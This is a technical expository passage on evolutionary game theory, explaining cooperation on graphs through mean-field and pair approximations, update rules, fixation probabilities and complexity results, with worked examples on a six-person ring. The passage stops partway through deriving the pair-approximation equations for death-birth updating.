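# Mean-field and pair approximations for cooperation on graphs, and the limits of tree-like assumptions

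## Games on graphs and how cooperation is measured

Evolutionary games on graphs model populations in which each individual interacts only with its neighbours. Individuals occupy the nodes of a graph, play a game with everyone they are linked to, and occasionally switch to the strategy of a neighbour, usually one who did well. Biologists interpret this switch as reproduction, with a successful individual's offspring taking over a neighbouring site, while social scientists interpret it as imitation. Much of the research asks when such populations come to cooperate, even though each individual would earn more by defecting.

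In an unstructured population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors earn more than cooperators, so selection drives cooperators out. A graph can change this because copying is local. A cooperator's descendants or imitators end up next to one another, so cooperators meet cooperators more often than their share of the population would suggest. The size of this effect is hard to calculate exactly, so theorists mostly rely on approximations. The mean-field approximation tracks only how common each strategy is. The pair approximation also tracks how often neighbours have the same strategy. Its derivation assumes a graph without short closed loops, but researchers also apply it to lattices and social networks, which contain many such loops.

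Interest in the subject grew quickly after Martin Nowak and Robert May published computer simulations in 1992. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review for physicists by Szabó and Fáth, describes the model. Players sit on a square lattice and play a simplified prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, in most versions the eight surrounding players. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets a temptation T (greater than 1) from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. All players then update at once, each copying the strategy of the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself.

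When T = 1.1, a single defector in a population of cooperators scores 8.8, more than any cooperator can, so all eight of its neighbours become defectors. The defectors in this three-by-three block now have defecting neighbours too, so they score less. Those at the corners score 5.5 and those along the sides 3.3, while each of them has a cooperating neighbour with at least 6. In the next round they all go back to cooperating, leaving only the original defector, and the cycle repeats forever. Szabó and Fáth report that with random starting patterns and T between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators and defectors keep invading each other, and the long-run share of cooperators hardly depends on how the population began. Cooperation survives in this model without players remembering past rounds or punishing anyone.

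### The donation game and the vocabulary of graphs

Most of the mathematical theory uses an even simpler game. In the donation game a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector does nothing. The payoffs to the player in each row are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

Defecting saves c whatever the partner does. In Nowak and May's game, by contrast, defecting gains T − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, so thresholds in b/c do not translate directly into thresholds in T. (The original papers write the temptation as b, which invites confusion with the benefit.)

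The degree k of a node is the number of its neighbours. A cooperator of degree k with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. In a regular graph, every node has the same degree. Lattices are regular, and so is a ring, where every node has two neighbours. A random regular graph also gives every node the same degree but otherwise draws the links at random. A cycle is a closed route along links that visits no node twice, and short cycles are rare in large random regular graphs.

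The clustering coefficient C is the probability that two neighbours of the same node are themselves neighbours. Suppose six people, numbered in order, sit around a table, and each is linked to the person on either side. Person 1's neighbours, 2 and 6, are not linked, so C = 0. If everyone is also linked to the people two seats away, person 1 has neighbours 2, 3, 5 and 6. Four of the six pairs among them are linked (2 and 3, 5 and 6, 2 and 6, 3 and 5), so C = 2/3. On a square lattice, C is 0 if each player has four neighbours and 3/7 if diagonal neighbours count too. The four-neighbour lattice has no triangles, but it has a cycle of length four around every square, so a graph with C = 0 can still have short cycles.

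### Four update rules on one small ring

A model also has to specify how strategies spread. Rules that update one individual at a time, with some chance involved, have largely replaced simultaneous copying of the best neighbour. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, set the fitness of an individual with payoff P to 1 − w + wP, where w is the strength of selection. As w rises from 0 to 1, fitness goes from being independent of the game to being determined entirely by payoff.

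On the same ring of six, persons 1, 2 and 3 cooperate and persons 4, 5 and 6 defect, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1. Person 2, between two cooperators, earns 4. Persons 1 and 3 each have one cooperating neighbour and earn 1. Defectors 4 and 6 also each have one cooperating neighbour and earn 3, while person 5 has none and earns 0. The fitness values of persons 1 to 6 are, in order, 1.0, 1.3, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.2. Only the two boundaries between cooperators and defectors can move, and they are symmetric, so we need only follow persons 3 and 4.

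Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the site, each winning with probability proportional to its fitness. If individual 4 dies, the cooperator 3 (fitness 1.0) competes with the defector 5 (0.9) and wins with probability 1.0/1.9, about 53%. If individual 3 dies, the defector 4 (1.2) competes with the cooperator 2 (1.3) and wins with probability 1.2/2.5, or 48%.

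In birth-death updating, reproduction comes first. An individual is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Cooperators gain a site when the offspring of cooperator 3 replaces defector 4, and lose one when the offspring of 4 replaces 3. The loss is more likely because 4 is fitter than 3.

In imitation updating, a randomly chosen individual either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. This works like death-birth updating, except that the current occupant also competes for the site. Person 4 becomes a cooperator with probability 1.0/(1.2 + 1.0 + 0.9), about 32%.

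Pairwise comparison needs the least information. A random individual looks at one random neighbour and copies that neighbour with a probability that rises with the payoff difference. This probability is often 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)), where Δ is the neighbour's payoff minus one's own and K is the noise. If individual 4 looks at individual 3, Δ is −2, and with K = 10 the chance of copying is 45%. If individual 3 looks at individual 4, the chance is 55%.

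The probabilities in the next table are for a single time step and include the chance that the rule picks the relevant individual.

| Update rule | Person 4 turns to cooperation | Person 3 turns to defection |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Birth-death | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Imitation | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Pairwise comparison | 3.8% | 4.6% |

The people, payoffs and links are the same in every row, but only death-birth updating moves the boundary in the cooperators' favour, because the rules differ in who competes with whom. Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, the cooperator at the boundary competes with the defector who exploits it. Under death-birth updating that defector dies, and the cooperator competes with person 5, who sits one place further back among defectors and receives nothing. Imitation falls in between. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that, on a long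 ring under weak selection, a cluster of cooperators tends to expand if b/c exceeds 2 under death-birth updating or 4 under imitation. Under birth-death updating the boundary tends to move in favour of defectors.

Whether selection can favour cooperation depends less on the order of birth and death than on whether payoffs matter in the second step, when neighbours of one site compete with each other. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, also study versions in which payoffs affect who dies. If a random individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a neighbour, with less fit neighbours more likely to be replaced, the condition for cooperation is the same as under death-birth updating. If an individual dies first, with less fit individuals more likely to die, and a random neighbour fills the gap, selection never favours cooperation, just as under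 birth-death updating.

### Weak and strong selection

Weak selection is the limit in which w is close to zero and payoffs change fitness only slightly. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the game is just one of many factors that contribute to an individual's fitness. It also simplifies the analysis, because without selection strategies spread by pure chance, and mathematicians can treat the game as a small disturbance of that well-understood process.

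The formula 1 − w + wP can give a negative fitness when selection is strong, because payoffs can be negative. A lone cooperator on the ring earns −2, so at w = 1 its fitness would be −2, which can't be used to weight a random choice. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) uses exp(βP) instead, with β as the selection strength. This is always positive, and for small β it is close to 1 + βP. Physicists usually speak of the noise K, which is the inverse of selection strength, so low noise means strong selection. In the example above, lowering K from 10 to 0.1 cuts the chance that person 4 copies person 3 from 45% to about two in a billion. Nowak and May's rule, where the best score always wins, has no noise.

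### Two meanings of "the level of cooperation"

Researchers who say that a graph promotes cooperation may mean either of two things.

One measure of cooperation is the fixation probability, the chance that a single cooperator's strategy takes over a population of defectors. None of the four rules can bring back a strategy that has died out, so without mutation a finite population ends up all cooperators or all defectors. The benchmark is 1/N, where N is the population size. Without selection, the descendants of exactly one of the N original individuals eventually fill the graph, so their chances add up to 1 and an individual in a random position has a chance of 1/N. Selection favours cooperation, in this sense, if a cooperator's fixation probability is above 1/N. The best-known result in the field, that death-birth updating favours cooperation when b/c exceeds k, uses this criterion.

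On a ring one can calculate the fixation probability by hand, because the cooperators always form one unbroken cluster and only its size matters. Let γⱼ be the probability that a cluster of size j shrinks in the next step, divided by the probability that it grows. The fixation probability is then

ρ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_(N−1)).

For the ring of six with death-birth updating and the payoffs used above, the fixation probability ρ is 14.8%, below the neutral 16.7%. Selection therefore opposes cooperation, although a cluster of three cooperators tends to grow. A lone cooperator gives to both neighbours and receives nothing, and the last defector receives from both neighbours. In such a small population, these unfavourable early and late stages outweigh the favourable middle one. On an otherwise identical ring of twenty, ρ is 7.6% against a neutral 5%, so selection favours cooperation.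 The fixation probability thus depends on the whole path from one cooperator to N, and on population size.

Meeting this criterion also does not mean that cooperation is likely to take over. On the ring of twenty, selection favours the cooperator, but its lineage still dies out more than nine times in ten.

The second meaning is the long-run fraction of cooperators in a population where both strategies persist. Nowak and May's simulations recorded this fraction, and it is the usual measure in the physics literature. Two strategies cannot coexist forever in a finite population under noisy imitation, since chance will eventually eliminate one of them, but Szabó and Fáth note that the time until this happens increases very rapidly with the population size N. For unstructured populations, they cite a calculation by Antal and Scheuring in which this time grows roughly as N ln N if at least one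 strategy can resist invasion by the other, and almost exponentially in N if the two tend to coexist. In the second case, a large population fluctuates around a balance between the strategies for longer than any simulation runs.

The most useful measure depends largely on selection strength, as Wang and colleagues show on a 100 by 100 lattice with death-birth updating and T = 1.7. At β = 0.01, the population drifts almost as if there were no game, and one strategy soon takes over. At β = 0.1, both strategies persist in a pattern that keeps changing. Fixation probabilities therefore suit weak selection, while long-run fractions suit stronger selection, at least in games and on graphs that allow coexistence.

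These two measures are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues point out that, under weak selection, the fixation probability equals the average final share of cooperators over many runs. A reported cooperation level of 40% may therefore mean that 40% of the runs ended with only cooperators, or that cooperators made up about 40% of the population in each run. An approximation may predict one of these outcomes well and the other badly.

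### Why exact answers are out of reach

Each node holds a cooperator or a defector, so a graph of N nodes has 2^N possible states. Finding the fixation probability means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, or about 10^30 unknowns for 100 nodes. An unstructured population has just N + 1 cases to consider, because only the number of cooperators matters. The ring is also simple, because the cluster that grows from one cooperator stays unbroken. Ohtsuki and colleagues explain that on almost any other graph this cluster breaks into pieces, which can take a vast number of shapes.

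A problem with many states is not necessarily hard, since a clever method might avoid listing them. *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* (Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2016) examines whether such a method can exist. Its results use the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially (such as N² or N³) with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

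Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues prove that computing the fixation probability, even with a small error allowed, is PSPACE-complete for two strategies with arbitrary payoffs under birth-death updating, with no restriction to weak selection. Allen and colleagues summarize this as showing that determining the outcome of games on graphs is PSPACE-complete when selection is not weak. When fitness is linear in payoff, the theorem is a little narrower. It covers models in which one graph determines who plays with whom and a second graph determines whose offspring can replace whom. For models that use a single graph for both, the problem has been proved to lie in PSPACE and to be #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No fast algorithm is known for problems this hard.

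The long-run fraction of cooperators is no easier to compute. In *Complexity of Spatial Games*, Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2022) also study copying the best neighbour on a square grid with eight neighbours, for T between 3/2 and 2, but allow some nodes and links to be missing. On such grids they build wires along which small groups of cooperators travel through a background of defectors, and junctions where these signals combine as in a computer's logic gates. A suitable grid can carry out any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Finding the average number of cooperators from a given start is therefore PSPACE-complete, and in general no known shortcut does fundamentally better than running the game. The run can be very long, since some of their grids with n nodes return to their starting pattern only after a number of steps exponential in roughly the square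 root of n.

These theorems rest on the widely held but unproven belief that the hard complexity classes really are harder. A fast algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still treats whether P = NP as an open question. The theorems also concern the worst case. Grids with carefully placed holes can behave like computers, but an intact lattice or a typical random regular graph need not be as unpredictable.

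Weak selection is much more tractable, because the calculation can start from the case where strategies spread by chance alone. The computing time of exact methods then grows only polynomially with N, but in practice it still becomes long for large populations. Wang and colleagues report that the largest population treated this way in the literature has about 5,000 nodes, while a laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000. Exact calculations must also be repeated for each new graph, whereas an approximation can yield a formula in b, c and k that covers a whole family of graphs. However, no fast approximation can be accurate for every graph and every selection strength, unless the common belief about the complexity classes is wrong. Theorists therefore have to compare each approximation with exact results or simulations to find out in which cases it holds.

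## Mean-field approximation: neighbours treated as random draws

The mean-field approximation replaces the 2^N states of a graph with a single number, the fraction x of cooperators. It does this by treating every neighbour as a random draw from the whole population. Takiguchi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation*, express the assumption as a binomial distribution. A player with k neighbours has exactly i cooperators among them with probability

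[k! / (i!(k − i)!)] xⁱ(1 − x)^(k−i),

whether the player itself cooperates or defects. The strategies of a player's neighbours are thus independent of each other and also of the player's own strategy. If q(X|Y) is the probability that a neighbour of a Y-player is an X-player, independence from one's own strategy means that q(C|C) = q(C|D) = x.

In the ring of six, with persons 1, 2 and 3 cooperating, neighbours are not random draws. Half the population cooperates, but q(C|C) is 2/3 and q(C|D) is 1/3. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators and defectors both earn 2 on average. The mean-field approximation leaves out the clustering that protects cooperators, so it gives average earnings of 1 for cooperators and 3 for defectors.

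### The replicator equation

The derivation is shortest for pairwise comparison. The number of cooperators can rise only if the randomly chosen individual defects and the neighbour it looks at cooperates. If neighbours are random draws, this happens with probability x(1 − x). The opposite case, a cooperator looking at a defector, has the same probability. Let U_C and U_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The defector then copies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(U_C − U_D)/K)), and the cooperator with the same expression after U_C and U_D trade places. Subtracting losses from gains gives

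dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[(U_C − U_D)/(2K)],

where one unit of time contains one update per individual on average. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, derive an equation of this form and then take the limit of weak selection. For small arguments tanh(z) is close to z, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(U_C − U_D)/(2K).

Apart from the factor 1/(2K), which only sets the speed, this is the replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory. Textbooks usually write it as dx/dt = x(U_C − Ū), where Ū = xU_C + (1 − x)U_D is the average payoff in the population. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average.

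Besides assuming independence, the derivation uses average payoffs in the copying probability, although players with the same strategy earn different amounts depending on their neighbours. This hardly matters under weak selection, because the copying probability is then almost linear in the payoff difference. The derivation also ignores chance fluctuations. Szabó and Fáth point out that ignoring them works as long as the possible states of the population stay close to their average, and that a finite population eventually departs from the equation. For the Moran process, which is birth-death updating without a graph, *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) proves that the replicator equation is the limit for large populations under weak selection.

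In the donation game, k random neighbours give a cooperator U_C = k(bx − c) and a defector U_D = kbx. The difference is −kc, so

dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh[kc/(2K)].

The right-hand side is negative whenever both strategies are present, so cooperators always decline. The benefit b cancels out because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to have a cooperating neighbour and so receive the same benefits on average, but only cooperators bear the cost of cooperating. Raising b therefore increases both payoffs equally and does not help cooperators spread.

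With k = 4, c = 1 and K = 300, the equation predicts that the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 10% in about 330 time units. Takiguchi and Hasegawa simulated this case with b = 2 on a random regular graph of 100,000 nodes. A formula that closely matches their simulations gives about 490 time units for the same fall, so the mean-field approximation predicts the right outcome but too fast a decline. The decline is slower in the simulations because players with the same strategy cluster. Copying only changes anything on links between a cooperator and a defector, and clustering makes these links a third less common than random draws would imply.

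### A second version, in which one neighbour is known

Researchers use the name "mean field" for two calculations that can give different answers. A game in which the two strategies coexist shows the difference. Its strategies are A and B, and the payoffs to the player in each row are:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | a = 0.7 | b = 0.4 |
| B | c = 1 | d = 0 |

These b and c are unrelated to the benefit and cost of the donation game. A player always does better by choosing the opposite of the partner's strategy, so a strategy has an advantage when it is rare.

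Let x now be the share of A-players. If all of a player's neighbours are random draws, an A-player earns 0.7x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.3x per game, and a B-player earns x. The two are equal at x = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. A-players earn more below this share and B-players earn more above it, so the population settles there. The number of neighbours does not affect the result.

Morita (2008), in *Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks*, reaches a different mean-field result by looking only at events that can change x. Morita's players live on a random regular graph. In each step, with probability 1 − m, a birth-death update takes place, and with probability m two neighbours swap places. (Morita writes q for the mobility m.) Under birth-death updating, the share of A rises only when an A-player's offspring replaces a B-neighbour. An A-player in this position has at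 least one B-neighbour for certain, and only its other k − 1 neighbours are open to chance. Let X = q(A|A) and Y = q(B|B). The A-player then earns on average 0.4 + 0.3(1 − 1/k)X per game. A B-player about to replace an A-neighbour earns 1 − (1 − 1/k)Y. Gains and losses balance when these payoffs are equal:

0.3X + Y = 0.6/(1 − 1/k).

Morita's second equation describes how strongly like players cluster once the pairs have settled down:

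X + Y = 1 + (1 − m)/[(1 + m)(k − 1)].

As m approaches 1, swaps vastly outnumber births and the last term disappears, leaving X + Y = 1. Since 1 − Y is q(A|B), we have q(A|A) = q(A|B), which is the mean-field assumption, and both equal x. For k = 4 the first equation is 0.3X + Y = 0.8. Replacing Y with 1 − X gives 0.7X = 0.2, so x = 2/7, or about 0.29.

The equilibrium share is thus half of what the first calculation gives, although positions are fully mixed in both. The certain B-neighbour lowers the A-player's payoff, since A earns less against B than against A. In the same way, the certain A-neighbour raises the B-player's payoff. For general k, the equilibrium is (4 − 6/(k − 1))/7, which approaches 0.57 only slowly:

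| Number of neighbours k | Equilibrium share of A |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.56 |
| no limit | 0.57 |

The first calculation applies to players who meet k random partners and then replace or imitate someone unrelated to those games. In the second, players also change places quickly, but they replace one of the k neighbours they have just played. How much this difference matters depends on the update rule. Under death-birth updating with weak selection, the equilibrium returns to 0.57 for every k, because all competitors for a vacant site are neighbours of the individual that died, so the known neighbour is the same for A-players and B-players.

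In the donation game with birth-death updating, both versions predict that cooperators decline. In the second, the benefit b also hurts cooperators, because a cooperator about to replace a defector has at least one neighbour who gives nothing, while a defector about to replace a cooperator has at least one who gives b. This raises the cooperator's disadvantage per game from c to c + b/k.

In a public goods game the two versions can predict different winners. Suppose each player forms a group with its k neighbours, cooperators contribute 1, and the group shares r times the total equally. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) treats all k co-players as random draws. A cooperator's group then has one more contributor on average than a defector's, because the cooperator itself contributes. The cooperator gets back r/(k + 1) of the 1 it contributes, so cooperation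 takes over if r > k + 1. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) instead compares a cooperator with a neighbouring defector. Each belongs to the other's group, so both groups have (k − 1)x + 1 contributors on average, where x is the fraction of cooperators. Both players receive the same share, but only the cooperator has contributed, so cooperators die out for every r. With k = 4 and r = 6, the cooperator is ahead by 0.2 in the first version and behind by 1 in the second. Takiguchi and Nemoto's more detailed equations, which follow whole neighbourhoods on a graph without cycles, put the boundary at r = k + 1 when noise is high, the same threshold as in the first, cruder version.

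### When random draws are a good description

The mean-field assumption holds if players choose new co-players at random each time or if everyone plays with everyone (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*). A fixed graph can approximate this if its degree is high. According to *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, under weak selection on a regular graph of degree k, the probability that a neighbour cooperates is 1/(k − 1) higher for a cooperator than for a defector. This difference is 1/3 for k = 4 and about 1/100 for k = 100.

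A small difference can still matter if the benefit is large, because it gives cooperators an extra b/(k − 1) per game, at a cost of c. With k = 10 and b/c = 15, the extra benefit is 15/9 of the cost, so cooperators earn more than defectors on average. The mean-field approximation therefore requires a degree that is high relative to b/c, and no fixed number of neighbours is enough for every donation game.

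Betz and colleagues tested the approximation under strong selection. Each link in their model is either depleted, which favours cooperation, or rich, which favours defection, and cooperation tends to make links rich. For one set of parameters, the mean-field equations predict that the population ends up all defectors if at most 20% cooperate at first, and all cooperators if at least 40% do. Simulations on a complete graph of 1,000 nodes, where every node is linked to every other, matched these predictions. When 30% cooperated at first, the outcome varied from run to run, depending on which side of the threshold the population fell by chance. On a random regular graph with k = 10, however, the approximation got even the type of outcome wrong, because cooperation grew from every starting share they tried, even 1%. With k = 4, the population moved towards an intermediate level of cooperation.

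Fast movement has a similar effect to high degree, since it separates players from their own offspring and imitators. In Morita's equation for k = 4, the difference between q(A|A) and q(A|B) is 1/3 without movement, 1/9 when swaps are as frequent as births, and less than 0.02 when there are nine swaps per birth. This is consistent with the simulations in *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players* (2009), where players who move about a plane keep cooperating if they do not move too fast and cooperating does not lower their payoff too much. But slow movement does not always bring a population steadily closer to the mean-field outcome. *Motion of influential players can support cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) reports a case where cooperation peaked at an intermediate mobility and vanished only when players moved faster.

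### What the approximation cannot represent

The mean-field equations depend on the graph only through its degree k. They give the same prediction for a square lattice, a random regular graph and a graph built from triangles if all three have k = 4, so they cannot be used to determine whether short cycles help or harm cooperation.

It also rules out cooperation in the noisy prisoner's dilemma, which combines Nowak and May's payoffs with pairwise comparison. Random neighbours give U_C = kx and U_D = kTx. Hence

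dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh[k(T − 1)x/(2K)].

For any T above 1, cooperators die out at every noise level K, and noise affects only how long this takes. The decline slows as cooperators become rare, because defectors have fewer of them to exploit. With k = 4, T = 1.1 and K = 0.4, a population that starts with half cooperators still has about 2% after 100 time units. Cooperators still die out if we assume one neighbour is known, because the cooperator's known neighbour is a defector and the defector's is a cooperator.

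The predicted critical temptation is therefore exactly 1 on every graph. In simulations from *Cooperation in noisy case* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki), cooperators survived above T = 1 on two kinds of random regular graph with k = 4, and the critical temptation depended on the noise and the graph.

Ignoring clusters can also make defectors look too resilient. In *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, Szabó, Antal and colleagues studied players who switch to cooperation with probability p and otherwise copy a random neighbour if it earns more. When defectors earn more, in the mean-field equation each defector is forced to cooperate at rate p and converts cooperators at rate (1 − p)x, where x is the fraction of cooperators. These rates balance at x = p/(1 − p), so defectors should persist until p reaches 1/2. On a ring they disappeared at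 p ≈ 0.23, because defectors stand next to other defectors and have fewer cooperators to convert than under random mixing.

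## Pair approximation: following neighbouring pairs

The pair approximation also tracks how often neighbours have the same strategy, so it can represent the clusters of cooperators that the mean-field approximation leaves out.

The pair approximation came to evolutionary game theory from ecology. Classical population models assume that individuals mix quickly and evenly through space. Van Baalen explains in *Pair Approximations for Different Spatial Geometries* (2000) that ecologists who wanted to include space could divide a population into subpopulations linked by migration, or model its spread as diffusion. But a forest has no clear boundaries between subpopulations, and in a diffusion model tiny fractions of an individual can drive a population's advance. The pair approximation instead starts from whole individuals at definite sites. Rand (1999), in *Correlation Equations and Pair Approximations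 for Spatial Ecologies*, credits Japanese researchers with pioneering it. Four of them, Matsuda, Ogita, Sasaki and Satō, applied it to organisms on a lattice in 1992, and their work already covered the evolution of altruism.

Physicists had used a similar method since 1935, when Hans Bethe calculated how atoms arrange themselves in an alloy. He treated an atom and its neighbours in detail and replaced the rest of the crystal with an average effect. This calculation is exact on an infinite regular graph without cycles, which is why physicists call such a graph a Bethe lattice. In *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma*, Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty (2026) describe the pair approximation as closely related to Bethe's method. The main difference is that Bethe studied matter in equilibrium, while the pair approximation follows a population that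 changes over time.

### Two variables for two strategies

The derivation works for any two strategies, so we call them A and B, with A standing for cooperation in the examples. Let p be the share of A-players, which the mean-field equations called x. Pick a random link and look at its two ends in random order. The pair frequency p(XY) is the probability of finding an X-player first and a Y-player second. Since q(X|Y) is the probability that a neighbour of a Y-player is an X-player,

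p(XY) = q(X|Y) p(Y),

where p(A) = p and p(B) = 1 − p. The order of the two ends makes no difference, so p(AB) = p(BA).

The two numbers p and q(A|A) now determine all the others. The frequency of AA pairs is p(AA) = p q(A|A). The remaining neighbours of A-players are B-players, so p(AB) = p − p(AA). Similarly, p(BB) = 1 − p − p(AB), and q(A|B) = p(AB)/(1 − p).

In the ring of six with three cooperators in a row, p = 1/2 and q(A|A) = 2/3. This gives p(AA) = 1/3, p(AB) = p(BA) = 1/6 and p(BB) = 1/3. Under the mean-field approximation all four would be 1/4.

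The difference r = q(A|A) − q(A|B) is a convenient measure of clustering. It equals the correlation between two neighbours' strategies, so it is 0 if the strategies are independent and 1 if neighbours always match. In the ring of six, r = 1/3.

### The closure for three players in a row

Pair frequencies cannot be followed on their own. Suppose a B-player next to an A-player dies. Whether the pair becomes AA depends on the dead player's other neighbours, so the equation for pairs contains the frequencies of three players in a row. The equation for three in a row contains still larger groups, and this continues until the equations cover the whole graph. The pair approximation stops at pairs by assuming that

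p(XYZ) = p(XY) p(YZ) / p(Y).

Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, write the same assumption as q(X|YZ) = q(X|Y), where q(X|YZ) is the probability that a neighbour of a Y-player is an X-player, given that another neighbour of that Y-player is a Z-player. Under this closure, knowing the other neighbour's strategy does not change the probability.

In the ring of six, the closure gives p(AAA) = (1/3 × 1/3)/(1/2) = 2/9, while the true value is 1/6, because only person 2 sits in the middle of three cooperators. For a defector between two cooperators, it gives p(ABA) = 1/18, but this pattern does not occur. The closure is meant for averages over a large population, so one small arrangement is a hard test. But the example shows that populations with the same pair frequencies can have different triple frequencies.

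Ecologists often count groups instead of using frequencies. If [XY] is the number of such pairs, counted once in each direction, the closure becomes

[XYZ] = [(k − 1)/k] [XY][YZ]/[Y].

The factor (k − 1)/k appears because the Z-player already occupies one of the Y-player's k neighbouring sites, which leaves k − 1 for the X-player.

Longer rows work in the same way. Das Bairagya and colleagues need four players in a row, because in their model two neighbours on a ring sometimes revise their strategies together. They play the donation game and change their strategies only if neither of them loses and at least one gains. Otherwise a single player revises alone and chooses whatever pays best against its neighbours. The earnings of a revising pair also depend on the player on either side, and the closure gives

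p(WXYZ) = p(WX) p(XY) p(YZ) / [p(X) p(Y)].

For b = 3 and c = 1, Das Bairagya and colleagues compared the predicted share of cooperators with simulations. The pair approximation stayed within one standard deviation of the simulated average however often players revised together. The mean-field approximation was clearly off when joint revision was frequent, because joint revision makes neighbours alike and the approximation treats them as random draws. A large ring has no short cycles, so this is a favourable case for the pair closure.

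### What has to be true for the closure to hold

The formula applies only when the two outer players are not neighbours, because it contains no term for a link between them. If they are neighbours, one can copy the other directly. Rand therefore counts triples that form a triangle separately from open ones, and later corrections for clustering rely on this distinction.

The closure also assumes that two players who share a neighbour have no other short connection. On a square lattice with four neighbours, two diagonal players are not linked but have two neighbours in common. The closure includes the connection through one of these neighbours and leaves out the other. It also treats three players in a straight line like three players around a corner, although only those around a corner have this second connection. Szabó and Fáth note that the frequencies of second-neighbour pairs are then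 inconsistent, while those of direct neighbours stay consistent. They expect the pair approximation to do better on Bethe lattices, where only one path connects any two players.

Finally, the outer players must depend on each other only through the present strategy of the middle player. This condition can fail even on a tree, which has no cycles. Suppose an A-player's strategy spreads to two of its neighbours. The A-player then dies, and the offspring of another neighbour, a B-player, takes its site. The outer two still match because they inherited their strategy from the same individual, but the player between them is now a B-player. The present strategies of neighbours do not fully capture this history, so the pattern ABA is more common than the closure implies when A-players are rare. The condition does hold for Bethe's alloys in equilibrium, with forces only between neighbours and no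 cycles, because once the middle atom's state is known, one outer atom gives no further information about the other.

Rand reports that in simulations of one host-parasite model, a susceptible host between two infected ones was 1.4 times as common as the closure predicted. The closure was acceptable for all the other triples that the equations needed.

The contact process, a simple model of infection on a lattice, helps to separate the effect of distant correlations from that of short cycles. Infected sites infect their neighbours at one rate and recover at another. According to Rand, the pair approximation is very accurate when the infection rate is fairly high, but poor near the critical rate, below which the infection dies out. The lattice has the same short cycles in both cases, whereas long-range correlations become important only near the critical rate.

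The closure allows distant players to be correlated. Szabó and Fáth show that it implies a correlation of r^d between players d steps apart along a row, where r is the correlation between neighbours. If r = 1/3, the correlation is 1/9 at two steps and 1/27 at three. The approximation is therefore inaccurate when correlations fade more slowly than this, or when triples contain patterns that pairs do not determine.

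The usual equations also treat all links as alike. In *Methods for approximating stochastic evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, Overton, Broom and colleagues (2019) derive the pair approximation from the exact random process and state each assumption where they use it. They first assume that a player's neighbours are independent of each other given that player's strategy, and then that players two steps away have no further influence. These assumptions close the equations, but every link still has its own probabilities, and the computing time grows exponentially with the highest degree in the graph. They get equations with a few variables for the whole population only after assuming that every link is equally likely to be in a given state. This assumption is natural on a regular graph.

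### The equations for death-birth updating

Ohtsuki and colleagues derive the equations for death-birth updating by considering what can happen in one time step. A B-player dies with probability 1 − p. By the closure, its k neighbours are independent of each other, and each is an A-player with probability q(A|B). The chance that exactly i of them are A-players is therefore

[k! / (i!(k − i)!)] q(A|B)ⁱ q(B|B)^(k−i).

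This is the binomial distribution from the mean-field approximation, but with q(A|B) in place of p. The neighbourhood of a B-player can now differ from that of an A-player.

If f_A and f_B are the fitness values of the A-players and B-players competing for the vacant site, an A-player's offspring fills it with probability

i f_A / [i f_A + (k − i) f_B].

Fitness is 1 − w + wP, as before, where P is the payoff. Each competitor has the dead B-player as one of its k neighbours, and the types of the other k − 1 follow the pair frequencies. In the donation game, a competing cooperator therefore earns b(k − 1)q(A|A) − ck on average, and a competing defector earns b(k − 1)q(A|B). Ohtsuki and colleagues give every competitor the average payoff for its type. As in the mean-field derivation, this makes almost no difference under weak selection.

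If an A-player's offspring wins, the number of A-players rises by one, so p rises by 1/N. The new A-player has i A-neighbours, so the number of links between A-players rises by i. The graph has kN/2 links, so p(AA) rises by 2i/(kN).

An A-player dies with probability p. The number i of A-players among its neighbours again has a binomial distribution, now with q(A|A) and q(B|A). A B-player's offspring fills the site with probability

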